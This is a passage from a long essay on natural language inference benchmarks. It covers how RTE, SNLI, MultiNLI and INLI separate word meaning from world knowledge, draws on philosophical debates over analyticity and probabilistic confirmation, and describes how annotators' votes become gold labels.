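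The guidelines for the second RTE challenge, which Poliak reprints, allow a reader to presuppose that a company has a CEO and that an employee is a person. They also mention a pair that depends on knowing that a country's president is one of its citizens. "An employee is a person" might be part of what "employee" means, but the citizenship of presidents is a matter of law. The guidelines treat both as common knowledge, which makes the labels more consistent but doesn't settle where knowledge of language ends and knowledge of facts begins.

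### Manning's reply

Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, replied in 2006 that organisers should not prescribe which inferences count. According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, he argued that the task should feel natural to untrained annotators and that systems should model the inferences people make in practical settings, including implicatures. In *Robust Textual Inference*, the abstract of a talk he gave that April, Manning (2006) described the task as drawing conclusions from any text "as a human would", using whatever common sense is necessary.

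He was thinking of applications. One of his example texts says that Jorma Ollila joined Nokia in 1985 and held several management posts "before taking the helm in 1992". A program that collects facts about companies should conclude that Ollila has been Nokia's CEO. To do so, it needs to know what the idiom means and something about how companies are run. Someone who wants a list of chief executives has no reason to care which part of that knowledge is linguistic.

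Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen answered Manning in a 2006 note titled "Circumscribing is not excluding". The title fairly describes their proposal of the year before, which was to keep implicatures and well-known facts in the test but identify them as such. They had also conceded that separating world knowledge from linguistic knowledge is "in any case artificial". They defended the separation as a way to divide the problem into manageable pieces, and suggested adding invented pairs to cover the different types of inference. In 2007 their research group at PARC entered a program in the third RTE challenge and ran it in a strict version and a looser one (Bobrow, Condoravdi and colleagues, *Precision-focused Textual Inference*).

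Manning's position makes sense for someone building a product but is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know what a score means. A program that gets the Ollila pair wrong may lack information about the idiom, or about the fact that the person running a company is usually its CEO, and the label "entailment" does not show which. Zaenen and colleagues' division would help, even if some of its boundaries are arbitrary.

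Most dataset builders nonetheless followed Manning. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski wrote in 2019 that the field had reached no formal consensus but had clearly moved towards favouring natural inferences over rigorous guidelines, with SNLI and MultiNLI as examples. Anyone who wanted to know which sentence pairs required knowledge of the world had to examine the pairs after the dataset was built.

### The knowledge in the RTE pairs

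LoBue and Yates (2011), in *Types of Common-Sense Knowledge Needed for Recognizing Textual Entailment*, started with the 600 pairs of the fifth RTE challenge and discarded those labelled "unknown" and those that a reader could solve mostly with grammar, synonyms and the general-to-specific relations in WordNet. One of the two researchers then wrote out an argument from the premise to the label for each of the remaining 108 pairs, which took more than three months. In one pair, the premise is that Nadya Suleman gave birth to octuplets and has six other children, and the hypothesis is that she has 14. The argument adds that octuplets are eight children and that eight plus six is fourteen.

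The arguments contained 221 such pieces of background knowledge. LoBue and Yates defined 20 categories that covered 215 of them, and asked five undergraduates to assign each of the 215 to a category. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. The percentages below are averages over the five students.

| Category | Example | Share | Kappa |
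|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | Sydney is in Australia | 16.5% | 0.927 |
| Functionality | A person has only one father | 8.7% | 0.663 |
| Definitions | A seat holds one person | 7.8% | 0.633 |
| Preconditions | A naturalised citizen was born elsewhere | 7.1% | 0.775 |
| Support or opposition | People support what they found | 6.6% | 0.684 |
| Arithmetic | 115 passengers and 6 crew are 121 people | 6.1% | 0.968 |
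| Membership | A minister is part of the government | 5.2% | 0.663 |
| Cause and effect | Someone welcomed into a group belongs to it | 4.9% | 0.591 |
| Synecdoche | Russia's president represents Russia | 4.4% | 0.829 |
| Parts | Forests have trees | 4.0% | 0.882 |
| Prominent relationship | "Da Vinci's Mona Lisa" is one he painted | 3.8% | 0.145 |
| Accountability | A nation's military is responsible for its bombings | 3.3% | 0.799 |
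| Omniscience | The text mentions every relevant charge | 3.3% | 0.828 |
| Argument types | Those who adopt children are people | 3.1% | 0.180 |
| Simultaneous conditions | Organisations pay their employees | 2.8% | 0.203 |
| Mutual exclusivity | People rarely work in government and the media at once | 2.7% | 0.640 |
| Probabilistic dependency | Two falling share prices are better evidence of a weak economy than one | 2.2% | 0.297 |
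| Cultural or situational | A half-hour drive is "near" | 2.1% | 0.267 |
| Public entities | Berlusconi is prime minister of Italy | 1.4% | 0.429 |
| Transitivity | A supporter of a party supports whoever it supports | 1.4% | 0.459 |

Overall kappa was 0.678, and LoBue and Yates concluded that the categories are well defined. Geography, the kind of knowledge that connects Paris to France, was the largest category and one of the easiest to recognise. LoBue and Yates cautioned that a different argument for the same label might have used different facts.

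The students were sorting items that LoBue and Yates had already classed as world knowledge, so their agreement does not show that world knowledge is separate from knowledge of words. The list contains a good deal that looks like word meaning. LoBue and Yates would have discarded a pair that needed only the inference from "murdered" to "killed", because WordNet covers that relation, but they kept "octuplets are eight children", which is the dictionary definition of the word. Definitions and functionality together account for as many of the statements as geography does.

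The omniscience category raises a similar problem. In one pair, the premise states that Fitzpatrick pleaded guilty to fraud and making a false report, and the hypothesis that he is accused of robbery is labelled a contradiction. The reader has to assume that the text would have mentioned a robbery charge. That assumption closely resembles the one behind conversational implicature, which Zaenen and colleagues attributed to the text rather than to knowledge of the world.

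Peter Clark examined about 20 pairs from the same challenge more closely in *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?* (2018). He mostly chose pairs that his own system, BLUE, had got wrong, including some in which the premise and hypothesis shared nearly all their words but there was no entailment. For each pair, he asked what it would take to reasonably infer the hypothesis. He used WordNet's glosses, which are short dictionary definitions, as a possible source, assuming they had been fully and correctly translated into logic, which nobody had done. Clark also acknowledged that methods relying heavily on knowledge had not done well in RTE evaluations. Because he selected mostly failures, his sample cannot show how common such pairs are. But he drew on one dictionary for both word meanings and facts, which suggests that the distinction between them helped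 little in practice.

*GLUE* (2018), a collection of language tests, states that every level of language understanding requires world knowledge and common sense, even choosing between the senses of a word. It reserves its "knowledge" label for sentence pairs that need more than this. In one such pair, "The reaction was strongly exothermic" entails "The reaction media got very hot". "Exothermic" means that the reaction gives off heat, so much of the inference comes from the definition. The rest requires some knowledge of physics, since a cooling system could carry the heat away and keep the media from getting very hot.

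### Meaning postulates and Quine's objection

Philosophers were debating whether knowledge of words can be separated from knowledge of the world long before RTE. They call a sentence analytic if it is true because of what its words mean, and synthetic if its truth also depends on how the world is. "Whoever murders someone kills them" is a typical candidate for an analytic truth, while "Paris is in France" is clearly synthetic if the distinction holds at all.

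Rudolf Carnap gave the distinction a precise form in "Meaning Postulates" (1952). To formal logic, "murdered" and "killed" are two unrelated symbols, and nothing follows from one about the other. Carnap's remedy was to add rules that record how meanings are related, such as:

For all x and y, if x murdered y, then x killed y.

A sentence is then analytic if it follows from logic and the postulates. Given this postulate, "Bill murdered John" strictly entails "Bill killed John". The inference about Rosa needs another rule, that whoever is in Paris is in France, which Carnap would have treated as a factual assumption instead of a postulate.

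However, both rules have the form "if this, then that", and the logic would work just as well with the geographical rule among the postulates. Carnap held that whoever sets up the language decides which postulates to include, rather than discovering them. Dataset organisers could make such a decision by publishing a list of postulates and a separate list of permitted facts. Their labels would then be consistent, but this would not establish that English has the same division between meaning and fact.

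W. V. Quine attacked the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). He accepted purely logical truths such as "No unmarried man is married" but objected to the analytic status given to sentences such as "No bachelor is married", which becomes a logical truth only when one replaces "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man". Explaining analyticity this way requires an explanation of synonymy.

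Dictionaries do not explain what makes two expressions synonyms, because lexicographers report synonyms that already exist. Another suggestion is that two expressions are synonyms if exchanging them never turns a true sentence into a false one. Suppose that every creature with a heart also has kidneys and vice versa. Then "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" pass this test in ordinary factual sentences, although they differ in meaning. They fail it in "Necessarily, every creature with a heart has a heart", which becomes false if the second "a heart" is replaced to give "Necessarily, every creature with a heart has kidneys". But if "necessarily" means "it is analytic that", using synonymy to explain analyticity is circular. Quine thought that Carnap's lists of semantic rules did no better, since they label certain sentences "analytic" without explaining what the label means.

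Quine himself thought that people test their beliefs against experience as a whole. They can keep any belief if they change enough of the others, and no belief is immune to revision. On this view, both inferences depend on beliefs, which differ only in degree. The belief that murder involves killing is much harder to give up than the belief that Paris is in France. A test that admits vocabulary and excludes geography may be convenient, but it does not separate two fundamentally different kinds of knowledge.

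Quine later allowed a more modest distinction, suggesting in *The Roots of Reference* (1974) that a sentence is analytic if everybody learns that it is true by learning its words. The inference from "murdered" to "killed" probably qualifies, because a child who does not know that murder involves killing has not yet learned the word. The inference from Paris to France does not, since a child can learn "Paris" as the name of the city with the Eiffel Tower and find out about the country later. This criterion works reasonably well for people but is of little use for a language model, which learns words and facts together.

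### The case for a distinction

H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied to Quine in "In Defense of a Dogma" (1956). They pointed out that people who know the words "analytic" and "synthetic" largely agree on how to apply them, even to sentences they haven't seen before. This agreement suggests that people are responding to a real difference.

Grice and Strawson compared two remarks about a neighbour's three-year-old. If someone says the child understands Russell's theory of types, an advanced piece of logic, the listener will not believe it but will know what it would be like for it to be true. If someone says the child is an adult, the listener will not know what the speaker means and will look for a figurative meaning. The inferences from "murdered" to "killed" and from "in Paris" to "in France" show a similar contrast. A listener who hears "Bill murdered John but didn't kill him" will ask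 what the speaker means by "murdered". "Rosa is in Paris but not in France" is easy to understand, and might be true if she is in Paris, Texas.

Grice and Strawson also answered the charge of circularity. Many words can be explained only through related words, and this does not make them meaningless. The possibility that people might one day reject any sentence does not undermine the distinction either, because rejecting a sentence after a word changes its meaning differs from rejecting it after the facts change. If lawmakers extended "murder" to cover attempts, someone could murder a person who survived, but the word would have changed its meaning. If France gave Paris to a neighbouring country, the inference about Rosa would fail, but "Paris" would keep its meaning.

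This is a convincing case that the two inferences differ, but a less convincing method for sorting whole datasets, because many pairs fall somewhere in between. For example, the RTE guidelines' "an employee is a person" could be a definition or a generalisation about workplaces. Asking speakers what they find intelligible might well produce both answers, since a person who hears that the police force's newest employee isn't a person may be puzzled or may think of a police dog.

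### Inference as part of meaning

Grice and Strawson still separate knowledge of meaning from knowledge of facts. By contrast, Wilfrid Sellars argued in "Inference and Meaning" (1953) that an inference such as "It is raining, therefore the streets will be wet" can be good as it stands. Many logicians would supply a missing premise, as they would for Rosa in Paris. For Sellars, it is a *material* inference, one that depends on the content of the sentences and not only on their logical form. He held that rules for material inferences are as essential to meaning as the rules of logic.

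Robert Brandom developed this into a general theory of meaning in *Making It Explicit* (1994). One of his examples is the inference from "Pittsburgh is to the west of Princeton" to "Princeton is to the east of Pittsburgh". Being able to draw this inference is part of understanding "west" and "east". A parrot that has learned to squawk "red" at red things does not understand the word, because it cannot infer that a red thing is coloured or that it is not green.

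For Sellars and Brandom, someone who never infers "killed" from "murdered" does not fully understand "murdered". Carnap would say much the same, but they differ from him on the Paris example. They also count inferring that Rosa was in France from her being in Paris as a good material inference, which needs no added premise about geography. On their view, knowing what follows from a claim about Paris is part of understanding the claim.

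But a person who thinks that Paris is in Italy seems to understand "Rosa was in Paris" quite well. They can infer that she was in a European city and not in New York at the time. Brandom can accommodate this, because he does not require a speaker to master every inference that involves a concept. In 1991, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked which inferences constitute meaning. If only some do, one needs a way to pick them out, which looks like the analytic-synthetic distinction again. If all of them do, two people who disagree about any fact about Paris mean different things by the name.

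Brandom accepts that what follows from a claim depends on what else a person believes, and he explains communication as keeping track of other people's commitments instead of sharing identical meanings. His account needs no sharp line between knowledge of words and knowledge of the world, but it makes it hard to say that failure on any one premise-hypothesis pair is a failure to understand language. A reader who doesn't infer "Rosa was in France" from "Rosa was in Paris" may have one mistaken belief, whereas a reader who can infer nothing from the sentence does not understand it, even if they can recite many facts about Paris.

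### Explicit and implied entailment

INLI, a dataset that Havaldar and colleagues built in 2025, comes closest to using Zaenen and colleagues' distinctions as labels. It pairs each of about 10,000 premises with four hypotheses, which are an explicit entailment, an implied entailment, a neutral hypothesis and a contradiction. Havaldar and colleagues used a language model, Gemini-Pro, to turn items from existing collections of indirect answers and social norms into premises with implied entailments. The model then altered each implied entailment to produce the other three hypotheses. In one example, Diane asks Sophie whether she would like to go to a party, and Sophie replies, "I am too tired". The explicit entailment is that Sophie claims to be too tired, and the implied entailment is that she would prefer not to go.

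By Havaldar and colleagues' definitions, "murdered, therefore killed" is explicit and "in Paris, therefore in France" is implied. That matches the intuitive division, but the "implied" label covers more than world knowledge, and they acknowledge in a footnote that they merged several distinctions from the study of meaning. A long deduction that uses no facts about the world would also be implied, like Sophie's excuse.

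People can apply it fairly consistently. The six authors labelled a sample of 200 pairs. Three of them judged each pair, and the majority matched the dataset's label 93.5% of the time. They had written the definitions and discussed practice examples beforehand, so other annotators might do less well.

They also trained a classifier to separate explicit from implied entailments and ran it on older datasets. It classed 3.7% of the entailments in MultiNLI as implied, 9.3% in SNLI, and 15.7% in ANLI, whose builders deliberately collected pairs that models got wrong. Two of the researchers checked 80 of these classifications and agreed with 92% of them. The percentages are rough estimates, because the classifier was trained on conversations and social situations and may miss entailments that depend on geography or arithmetic.

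The best model that Havaldar and colleagues trained on INLI, T5-XXL, labelled 92.4% of all test pairs correctly and 88.5% of the implied entailments. Larger models that saw only eight examples did worse. GPT-4o scored 74.9% overall and 60.8% on implied entailments, and Gemini-Pro scored 77.0% and 62.8%. Havaldar and colleagues write that every model did worse on the implied entailments, but in their results Claude 3 Sonnet scored higher on them (73.8%) than overall (68.6%). All of these models are now old. The scores understate how often the models detected entailment, because labelling an implied entailment "explicit" counts as an error.

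Combining the two labels into a single "entailment" removes that difficulty. T5-XXL scored 77.8% on this version after training on the older datasets, and 90.9% after further training on INLI, with little change in its scores on the older tests. The improvement did not carry over equally to every kind of implied meaning. A model trained only on INLI's conversations scored 96.5% on other conversations but 69.5% on the pairs about social situations. Some of that drop may come from the different style of the premises. But one of the social pairs requires knowing how diners react to a food fight in an elegant restaurant, and training on indirect answers such as Sophie's would not teach a model that.

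## The rule that knowledge may help the premise but not replace it

The organisers of the RTE challenges never settled where knowledge of words ends and knowledge of the world begins, but they limited how either kind may be used. NIST's *Textual Entailment Search Pilot* (2009), a set of instructions for part of the fifth challenge, states the rule: "text and knowledge entail H, but knowledge alone cannot entail H". A reader may use the fact that Paris is in France to get from "Rosa was in Paris on Monday" to "Rosa was in France on Monday", but not to get from "Rosa likes Paris" to "Paris is in France", because that conclusion follows from the fact alone.

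The format of the later challenges shows the purpose of the rule. In 2011 NIST gave systems a hypothesis and up to 100 sentences from a set of ten news articles, and asked for every sentence that entailed the hypothesis. Some sentences in such articles were fragments like "On the net:" or "1994". If common knowledge alone could establish an entailment, each fragment would entail every hypothesis that readers already knew to be true, and a search for evidence about a well-known fact would return the whole collection.

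Another reason for the rule is that some facts change. *Textual Entailment* (Choi, 2015), a set of lecture slides adapted from Ido Dagan, Dan Roth and others, gives this reason, with the example of who is president of the United States. A system that looks up the hypothesis on the web may find a name that is right today but wrong for the year the text was written. Dagan, Roth and Zanzotto (2007) had already taught the rule in a conference tutorial, *Semantic Knowledge for Textual Entailment*.

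In NIST's instructions to annotators, "Its second flight was absolutely successful" entails that the Airbus A380 flew its maiden test flight, where the context shows that "its" refers to the A380. The reader infers this from the second flight mentioned in the sentence and the general knowledge that a second flight requires a first. By contrast, a quotation in which someone calls "the problem" man-made does not entail that ice is melting in the Antarctic, even where the context shows that he means melting ice. The reader must already know about the ice to understand him, and the sentence adds nothing to that knowledge.

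This reasoning has an odd result for an article about 2003 UB313, a distant icy body, which reports that a telescope in Hawaii first spotted "the moon" on September 10. NIST judged that the sentence does not entail "2003 UB313 has a moon", since a reader who knows whose moon it is already knows the hypothesis. But a writer who mentions UB313's moon is committed to its having one, and Zaenen and colleagues would have credited that commitment to the text. NIST also judged that a sentence about how calmly Londoners behaved "during the attacks" does entail that an attack occurred in London, although the reader again needs the context to know which attacks the writer means. The two judgements are hard to reconcile. The rule works best when a reader can understand the premise without already knowing the hypothesis.

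### The capsule and the moon

NIST's *RTE-5 Main Task Guidelines* (2009) illustrate the rule with a pair about the astronaut Gus Grissom. Slightly reworded, it runs:

- Premise: The recovery of Grissom's capsule, in which he had made a short spaceflight in July 1961, fell on the 30th anniversary of the first moon landing.
- Hypothesis: The moon was first touched by mankind in 1969.

The correct label is "unknown", the RTE term for "neutral". NIST explains that ordinary readers probably know that the hypothesis is true but cannot infer it from the text. This explanation is right for a reader who knows the date of the moon landing but nothing about the capsule, because the premise mentions an anniversary without giving the year of the recovery. A reader who assumed that the navy picked up the capsule on the day of the flight would calculate that people first landed on the moon in 1931.

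According to NASA's *Liberty Bell 7*, the capsule sank in the Atlantic after splashdown because of a problem with the hatch, and salvagers brought it up in 1999. The Associated Press report, carried in Deseret News' *Liberty 7 capsule pulled from ocean after 38 years*, noted that the recovery coincided with the anniversary. A reader who knows the year can subtract 30 from 1999 to get 1969.

The 1999 recovery of Grissom's capsule implies nothing about the moon by itself. It is a linking fact, like the location of Paris, so the ban on knowledge alone does not exclude it. The label depends instead on the requirement that the knowledge be *common*. Most people know where Paris is, but few know when salvagers raised the capsule. "Unknown" is therefore correct for typical readers but wrong for historians of spaceflight, as Korman and colleagues' definition would predict, since it is relative to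 a group of readers.

The format of the test also matters. The main task of the fifth challenge used isolated pairs, but in 2011 annotators interpreted each sentence together with the publication date of its article. Someone who read about the recovery in a newspaper dated July 1999 would have known the missing year from that date.

NIST applied the same restriction to a pair about the novelist Orhan Pamuk. The premise is that his trial "is expected to start on December 16", and the hypothesis is that he went to court on that day. Another article in the collection showed that the trial started when expected. That fact also supports the hypothesis only in combination with the premise, which gives the date. NIST nevertheless told annotators not to use it and to rely on the common knowledge that courts quite often postpone trials. The label was therefore "no entailment", although NIST conceded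 that opinions may differ on how predictable an event is.

### What "knowledge alone" has to mean

If we swap what is known and unknown about the capsule, we get an ordinary entailment. With the same premise and the hypothesis "The capsule was recovered in 1999", the linking fact is that the first moon landing took place in 1969, which most readers know. But a reader could then reason in a circle, using 1969 to work out that the capsule was recovered in 1999, and then using 1999 to "derive" that the landing was in 1969. Each step is correct, but the second adds nothing to what she knew at the start.

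To rule this out, one has to be precise about which knowledge the rule refers to. NIST's explanation suggests that it refers only to the knowledge the reader uses in the inference. On this reading, a premise P entails a hypothesis H if there is some set K of commonly known facts such that P and K together entail H and K alone does not. For example, "Paris and Lyon are in France" entails "Paris is in France", and K can be empty. If the rule referred to everything common readers know, this entailment would absurdly fail, because their knowledge already includes the hypothesis.

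However, the narrower reading lets the forbidden pairs back in. Anyone who knows that Paris is in France can also be sure of this conditional:

If Rosa likes Paris, then Paris is in France.

The conditional alone does not entail that Paris is in France, since Rosa may not like Paris, but the conditional and "Rosa likes Paris" together do. If K may contain such conditionals, then every premise entails every hypothesis that readers know to be true, so the rule excludes nothing.

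The natural reply is that a reader accepts the conditional only because she already accepts its second half. The rule must therefore also require that the reader's grounds for the facts in K not include the hypothesis. Someone who read about the salvage in 1999 meets this condition and may use the year to date the moon landing, but someone who worked out the year from the date of the landing does not. Annotators probably apply a condition like this without thinking about it, but a formal definition of the rule has to state it.

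### Entailment as a rise in probability

Glickman and Dagan (2005), in *A Probabilistic Setting and Lexical Cooccurrence Model for Textual Entailment*, proposed a formal definition that compares the hypothesis before and after reading. They imagine a source that produces texts and, with each text, a hidden "possible world", which assigns true or false to every hypothesis. A text *t* probabilistically entails a hypothesis *h* if

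P(h true | t) > P(h true).

The left-hand side is the probability of the hypothesis given that the source has produced the text, and the right-hand side is the prior belief in the hypothesis. Glickman and Dagan add that applications would typically need the left-hand side to be high as well. They leave aside texts that count against a hypothesis.

Their example is "John was born in France" and "John speaks French". The first sentence does not strictly entail the second but makes it much more likely. In an illustrative group of 1,000 people that includes John, 50 speak French, 20 were born in France, and 19 belong to both groups. Without the first sentence, the probability that John speaks French is 50/1,000, or 0.05. Given that he was born in France, it is 19/20, or 0.95. The probability has risen and is now high, so the pair passes both tests.

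Both tests are necessary because if one statement raises the probability of another, the second also raises the probability of the first, but may not entail it. In the same population, learning that John speaks French raises the probability that he was born in France from 0.02 to 19/50, or 0.38. This is also a 19-fold increase, but "John speaks French" does not entail "John was born in France". NIST's guidelines for the fifth challenge make the same distinction informally. "John purchased the book" entails "John paid for the book", because people very rarely purchase something without paying for it. "Mary criticized the proposal" does not entail "Mary rejected the proposal", although critics of a proposal are presumably more likely than other people to reject it.

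The definition takes into account that somebody produced the text, not only that the text is true. Most people whose fathers were born in Italy were born there themselves. But when Glickman and Dagan typed "His father was born in Italy" into a search engine, they found that writers who mention this are usually describing someone born elsewhere. The text therefore does not probabilistically entail "He was born in Italy". This is sensible, since readers draw conclusions from what a writer chooses to mention.

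The same calculation for the moon pair gives different answers for different readers. The table also includes a constructed pair in which the premise is evidence *against* a hypothesis that was almost certain. All the figures are illustrative.

| Premise and hypothesis | What the reader knows | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| John was born in France; John speaks French | Nothing about John | 0.05 | 0.95 |
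| Grissom's capsule; moon landing in 1969 | The landing was in 1969 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Grissom's capsule; moon landing in 1969 | The capsule came up in 1999 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Grissom's capsule; moon landing in 1969 | Neither date | 0.10 | 0.102 |
| Alex is an astronaut; Alex has never walked on the moon | Nothing about Alex | 0.9999999 | 0.98 |

If a reader already knows the date of the landing, the premise changes nothing, and the definition agrees with NIST's label. If she knows only the year of the salvage, the definition makes the pair an entailment. If she knows neither date, she still learns a little, because the recovery cannot have come before the flight in 1961, so the first landing cannot have come before 1931. Suppose she had given the years before 1931 a probability of 0.02. Ruling them out raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.10 to 0.10/0.98, or about 0.102. This increase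 satisfies the inequality, but the pair is not an entailment because the definition also requires a high probability.

The astronaut pair fails the other way, because its premise makes the hypothesis less probable. Hardly anyone has walked on the moon, and most astronauts have not, so the hypothesis that Alex has not is still very probable. But a reader could not sensibly give Alex's profession as a reason to believe it.

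In 1962, Rudolf Carnap distinguished how probable a hypothesis is on the evidence, which he called firmness, from how much the evidence increases its probability. Maher, in *Confirmation Theory*, calls the two notions absolute and incremental confirmation. *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support* (2022) rebuilds Carnap's project around incremental confirmation. The standard RTE definition, that a reader would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true", explicitly mentions only firmness. The word "infer" implies an increase, as does the phrase "on the basis of the content of T" in *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*. An annotator who overlooks those words and asks only whether the hypothesis is probably true will mark both the astronaut pair and the moon pair as entailments.

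Requiring both quantities still does not reproduce every contested verdict. For example, the raffle pair meets both requirements because entering a raffle raises the probability of losing it to a high level.

### When the reader is already certain

The inequality fails when the reader is already certain of the hypothesis. If P(h true) = 1, then P(h true | t) = 1 for every text that the source could produce, so no text can raise the probability. For a reader who is certain that Paris is in France, neither "Paris and Lyon are in France" nor "Paris is in France" probabilistically entails that Paris is in France. The broad reading of NIST's rule produced the same absurd result. A reader who is only nearly certain avoids it in principle, but a text can raise the probability by at most 1 − P(h true). With a prior of 0.9999, even a premise that states the hypothesis raises its probability by at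 most 0.0001.

Glickman and Dagan accept this result for tautologies, on the grounds that nobody needs a text to support them. This also resolves the problem that the sentence about El Paso posed for the strict definition. For ordinary facts, they define the prior independently of the actual world. The hidden world that accompanies a text need not match reality, and reflects only inferences related to that text. "Paris is the capital of France" may therefore have a prior below 1, and may well be false in the hidden world of a text that has nothing to do with Paris or France.

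In a companion paper, *A Probabilistic Classification Approach for Lexical Textual Entailment*, Glickman, Dagan and Koppel (2005) used such a prior in a working program. They estimated the prior of each word in a hypothesis from the share of Reuters news stories that contained it, without using any knowledge of geography. The program answered "entailment" whenever the text raised the estimated probability of the hypothesis. They tested it on 50 hypotheses, each paired with 20 texts. It agreed with human judges on about 70% of the pairs, and the judges had accepted 48% of them. The experiment is a weak test of the definition because the program treated a hypothesis as a collection of separate words. For example, it accepted "federal reserve raise interest rates" on the basis of a story in which the Federal Reserve left rates unchanged.

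Lowering the prior lets the premise about Paris and Lyon entail "Paris is in France", because the premise can raise a prior of 0.5 to 1. But Glickman and Dagan also want "live in Paris" to entail "live in France", which creates a new problem. Suppose the text "Rosa was in Paris" gives "Rosa was in France" a probability of 0.95. Rosa can hardly have been in both at the same moment unless Paris is in France, so the text must also raise the probability of "Paris is in France" from 0.5 to about 0.95. By the definition, "Rosa was in Paris" then entails "Paris is in France", which NIST's rule forbids.

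The same prior cannot serve for both pairs, because the location of Paris has to be uncertain when it is the hypothesis and known when it is a linking fact. The definition therefore needs a prior that leaves out the hypothesis of the pair at hand and keeps everything else. A prior with no knowledge at all would not work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* compares Carnap's probability measures to the beliefs of someone at the beginning of their intellectual life, and such a person would be unsure where Paris is in both cases.

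### The problem of old evidence

Philosophers of science have tried to build a prior of this kind, because they use the same inequality. On the Bayesian account, as Barnes (2009), in *Postlude on old evidence*, explains, evidence confirms a theory if it raises the theory's probability. Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that this makes trouble for evidence that scientists already have. Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, gives the standard example. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. Einstein then found that general relativity explained it, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. But if the evidence E is already certain, P(E) = 1, and Bayes's theorem gives, for a theory T,

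P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E) ≤ P(T).

The shift in Mercury's orbit would then give general relativity no support at all.

Glymour's problem concerns evidence that is already known, whereas in the Paris example the reader already knows the hypothesis. Either can happen in an inference task. A reader who is already certain of the premise learns nothing from it, so it cannot raise the probability she assigns to anything else.

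Colin Howson answered by asking how much the scientist's confidence in the theory would change if she did not yet know the evidence and then learned it. For an inference task, the corresponding question is how much the premise would support the hypothesis for a reader who knew everything she now knows except the hypothesis. A careful annotator does something close to this with the moon pair when she sets aside her memory of 1969 and checks whether the text would lead her to the same conclusion.

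Charles Chihara objected that one cannot remove a single belief without changing others, because beliefs are connected. A reader who sets aside "the first moon landing was in 1969" still knows that Apollo 11 made the first landing and flew in 1969, which together imply the belief she set aside. She must give up one of these as well, and nothing determines which. The conditional about Rosa causes trouble for the same reason. It is one of the many beliefs that come with believing that Paris is in France, so a reader who sets that belief aside must set aside the conditional too.

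Howson replied in *The 'old evidence' problem* (1991) that objections of this kind are easily dissolved. Glymour (1996) argued that counterfactual degrees of belief lead to incoherence. Sprenger agrees with Howson that confirmation is a counterfactual matter, but finds the imagined beliefs too indefinite to show whether old evidence supports a theory strongly, weakly or not at all. This vagueness matters less for labelling sentence pairs than for measuring support in physics, because an annotator needs to know only whether the premise supplies a fact, not exactly how much support it gives. No matter how a reader imagines not knowing where Paris is, she could learn this from "Paris and Lyon are in France" but not from "Rosa likes Paris".

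Daniel Garber and others developed another response in 1983. They argued that Einstein discovered that his theory accounted for the shift in Mercury's orbit, rather than the shift itself, and that learning of this connection raised his confidence. This response fits the inference task rather well. A reader who is certain where Paris is can still learn that a particular sentence supports "Paris is in France", and the label is supposed to record that connection. But the response does not define the connection.

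### Five pairs under five definitions

The next table shows which label is correct under each of five definitions. The reader knows that Paris is in France and that the first moon landing was in 1969, but not when the capsule came up. "Known facts fixed" is strict entailment restricted to situations that agree with what this reader knows about geography and history. "High probability" requires only that the hypothesis be very likely after reading the premise. "High and raised" is Glickman and Dagan's definition with the reader's actual beliefs as the prior. The last column is NIST's rule, on the narrower reading and without the trick conditionals. A probability of 0.95 counts as high.

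| Premise; hypothesis | Strict entailment | Known facts fixed | High probability | High and raised | Text plus knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris and Lyon are in France; Paris is in France | entailment | entailment | entailment | neutral | entailment |
| Rosa was in Paris; Rosa was in France | neutral | entailment | entailment | entailment | entailment |
| Rosa likes Paris; Paris is in France | neutral | entailment | entailment | neutral | neutral |
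| Grissom's capsule; moon landing in 1969 | neutral | entailment | entailment | neutral | neutral |
| John was born in France; John speaks French | neutral | neutral | entailment | entailment | entailment |

A system with the same knowledge could ignore the premise and answer "entailment" whenever that knowledge already supports the hypothesis. It would give that answer for the two pairs that end in "Paris is in France" and for the moon pair. If the known facts are fixed, or if high probability is enough, all three answers are correct, so answering from prior knowledge alone is not an error. Under strict entailment and under NIST's rule, only the answer about Paris and Lyon is correct.

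If the prior is what the reader actually believes, "high and raised" makes all three answers wrong, including the one where the premise states the hypothesis. That is a reason to reject this version of the definition, since it would mark any reader who knew where Paris was wrong for the same answer. NIST's rule gives more sensible labels, but they depend on what the reader is assumed to know. For a reader who remembers the salvage in 1999, the moon pair is an entailment, and the system that ignores the premise also gets it right.

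## What human labels measure

The annotators who label large datasets work from short instructions with a few examples, not from any of these five definitions. Researchers usually treat the majority's choice as the correct answer. A model's score therefore measures how often it agrees with those annotators, and interpreting the score requires knowing how they judged.

### From votes to a label

SNLI's instructions, which Bowman and colleagues reproduce, use a caption about two dogs running through a field. In their examples, "There are animals outdoors" is definitely true of the photo, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is definitely false, because the dogs cannot run and sit at once. MultiNLI's instructions are nearly identical but refer to a "situation or event" instead of a photo. Another caption dataset had looser instructions,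 printed in *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017), which told annotators to answer "yes" if the sentence "definitely (or very probably)" fitted the scene.

The photo helps annotators decide whether two sentences are about the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both describe the same sinking. Annotators who never assume that two sentences describe the same event will find very few contradictions. But if they always assume it, even "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because one event cannot be both. Bowman and colleagues hoped to greatly reduce this problem by tying each pair to a single photo.

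Most SNLI pairs have only one label, the one the writer of the hypothesis was aiming for. For about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set, four more workers each chose a label. If at least three of the five labels matched, the majority label became the "gold label" used for scoring. About 2% of these pairs had no majority, and standard evaluations leave them out. Williams and colleagues used the same procedure for MultiNLI. They also labelled 1% of the validation pairs themselves and paid workers a $1 bonus for matching their answers.

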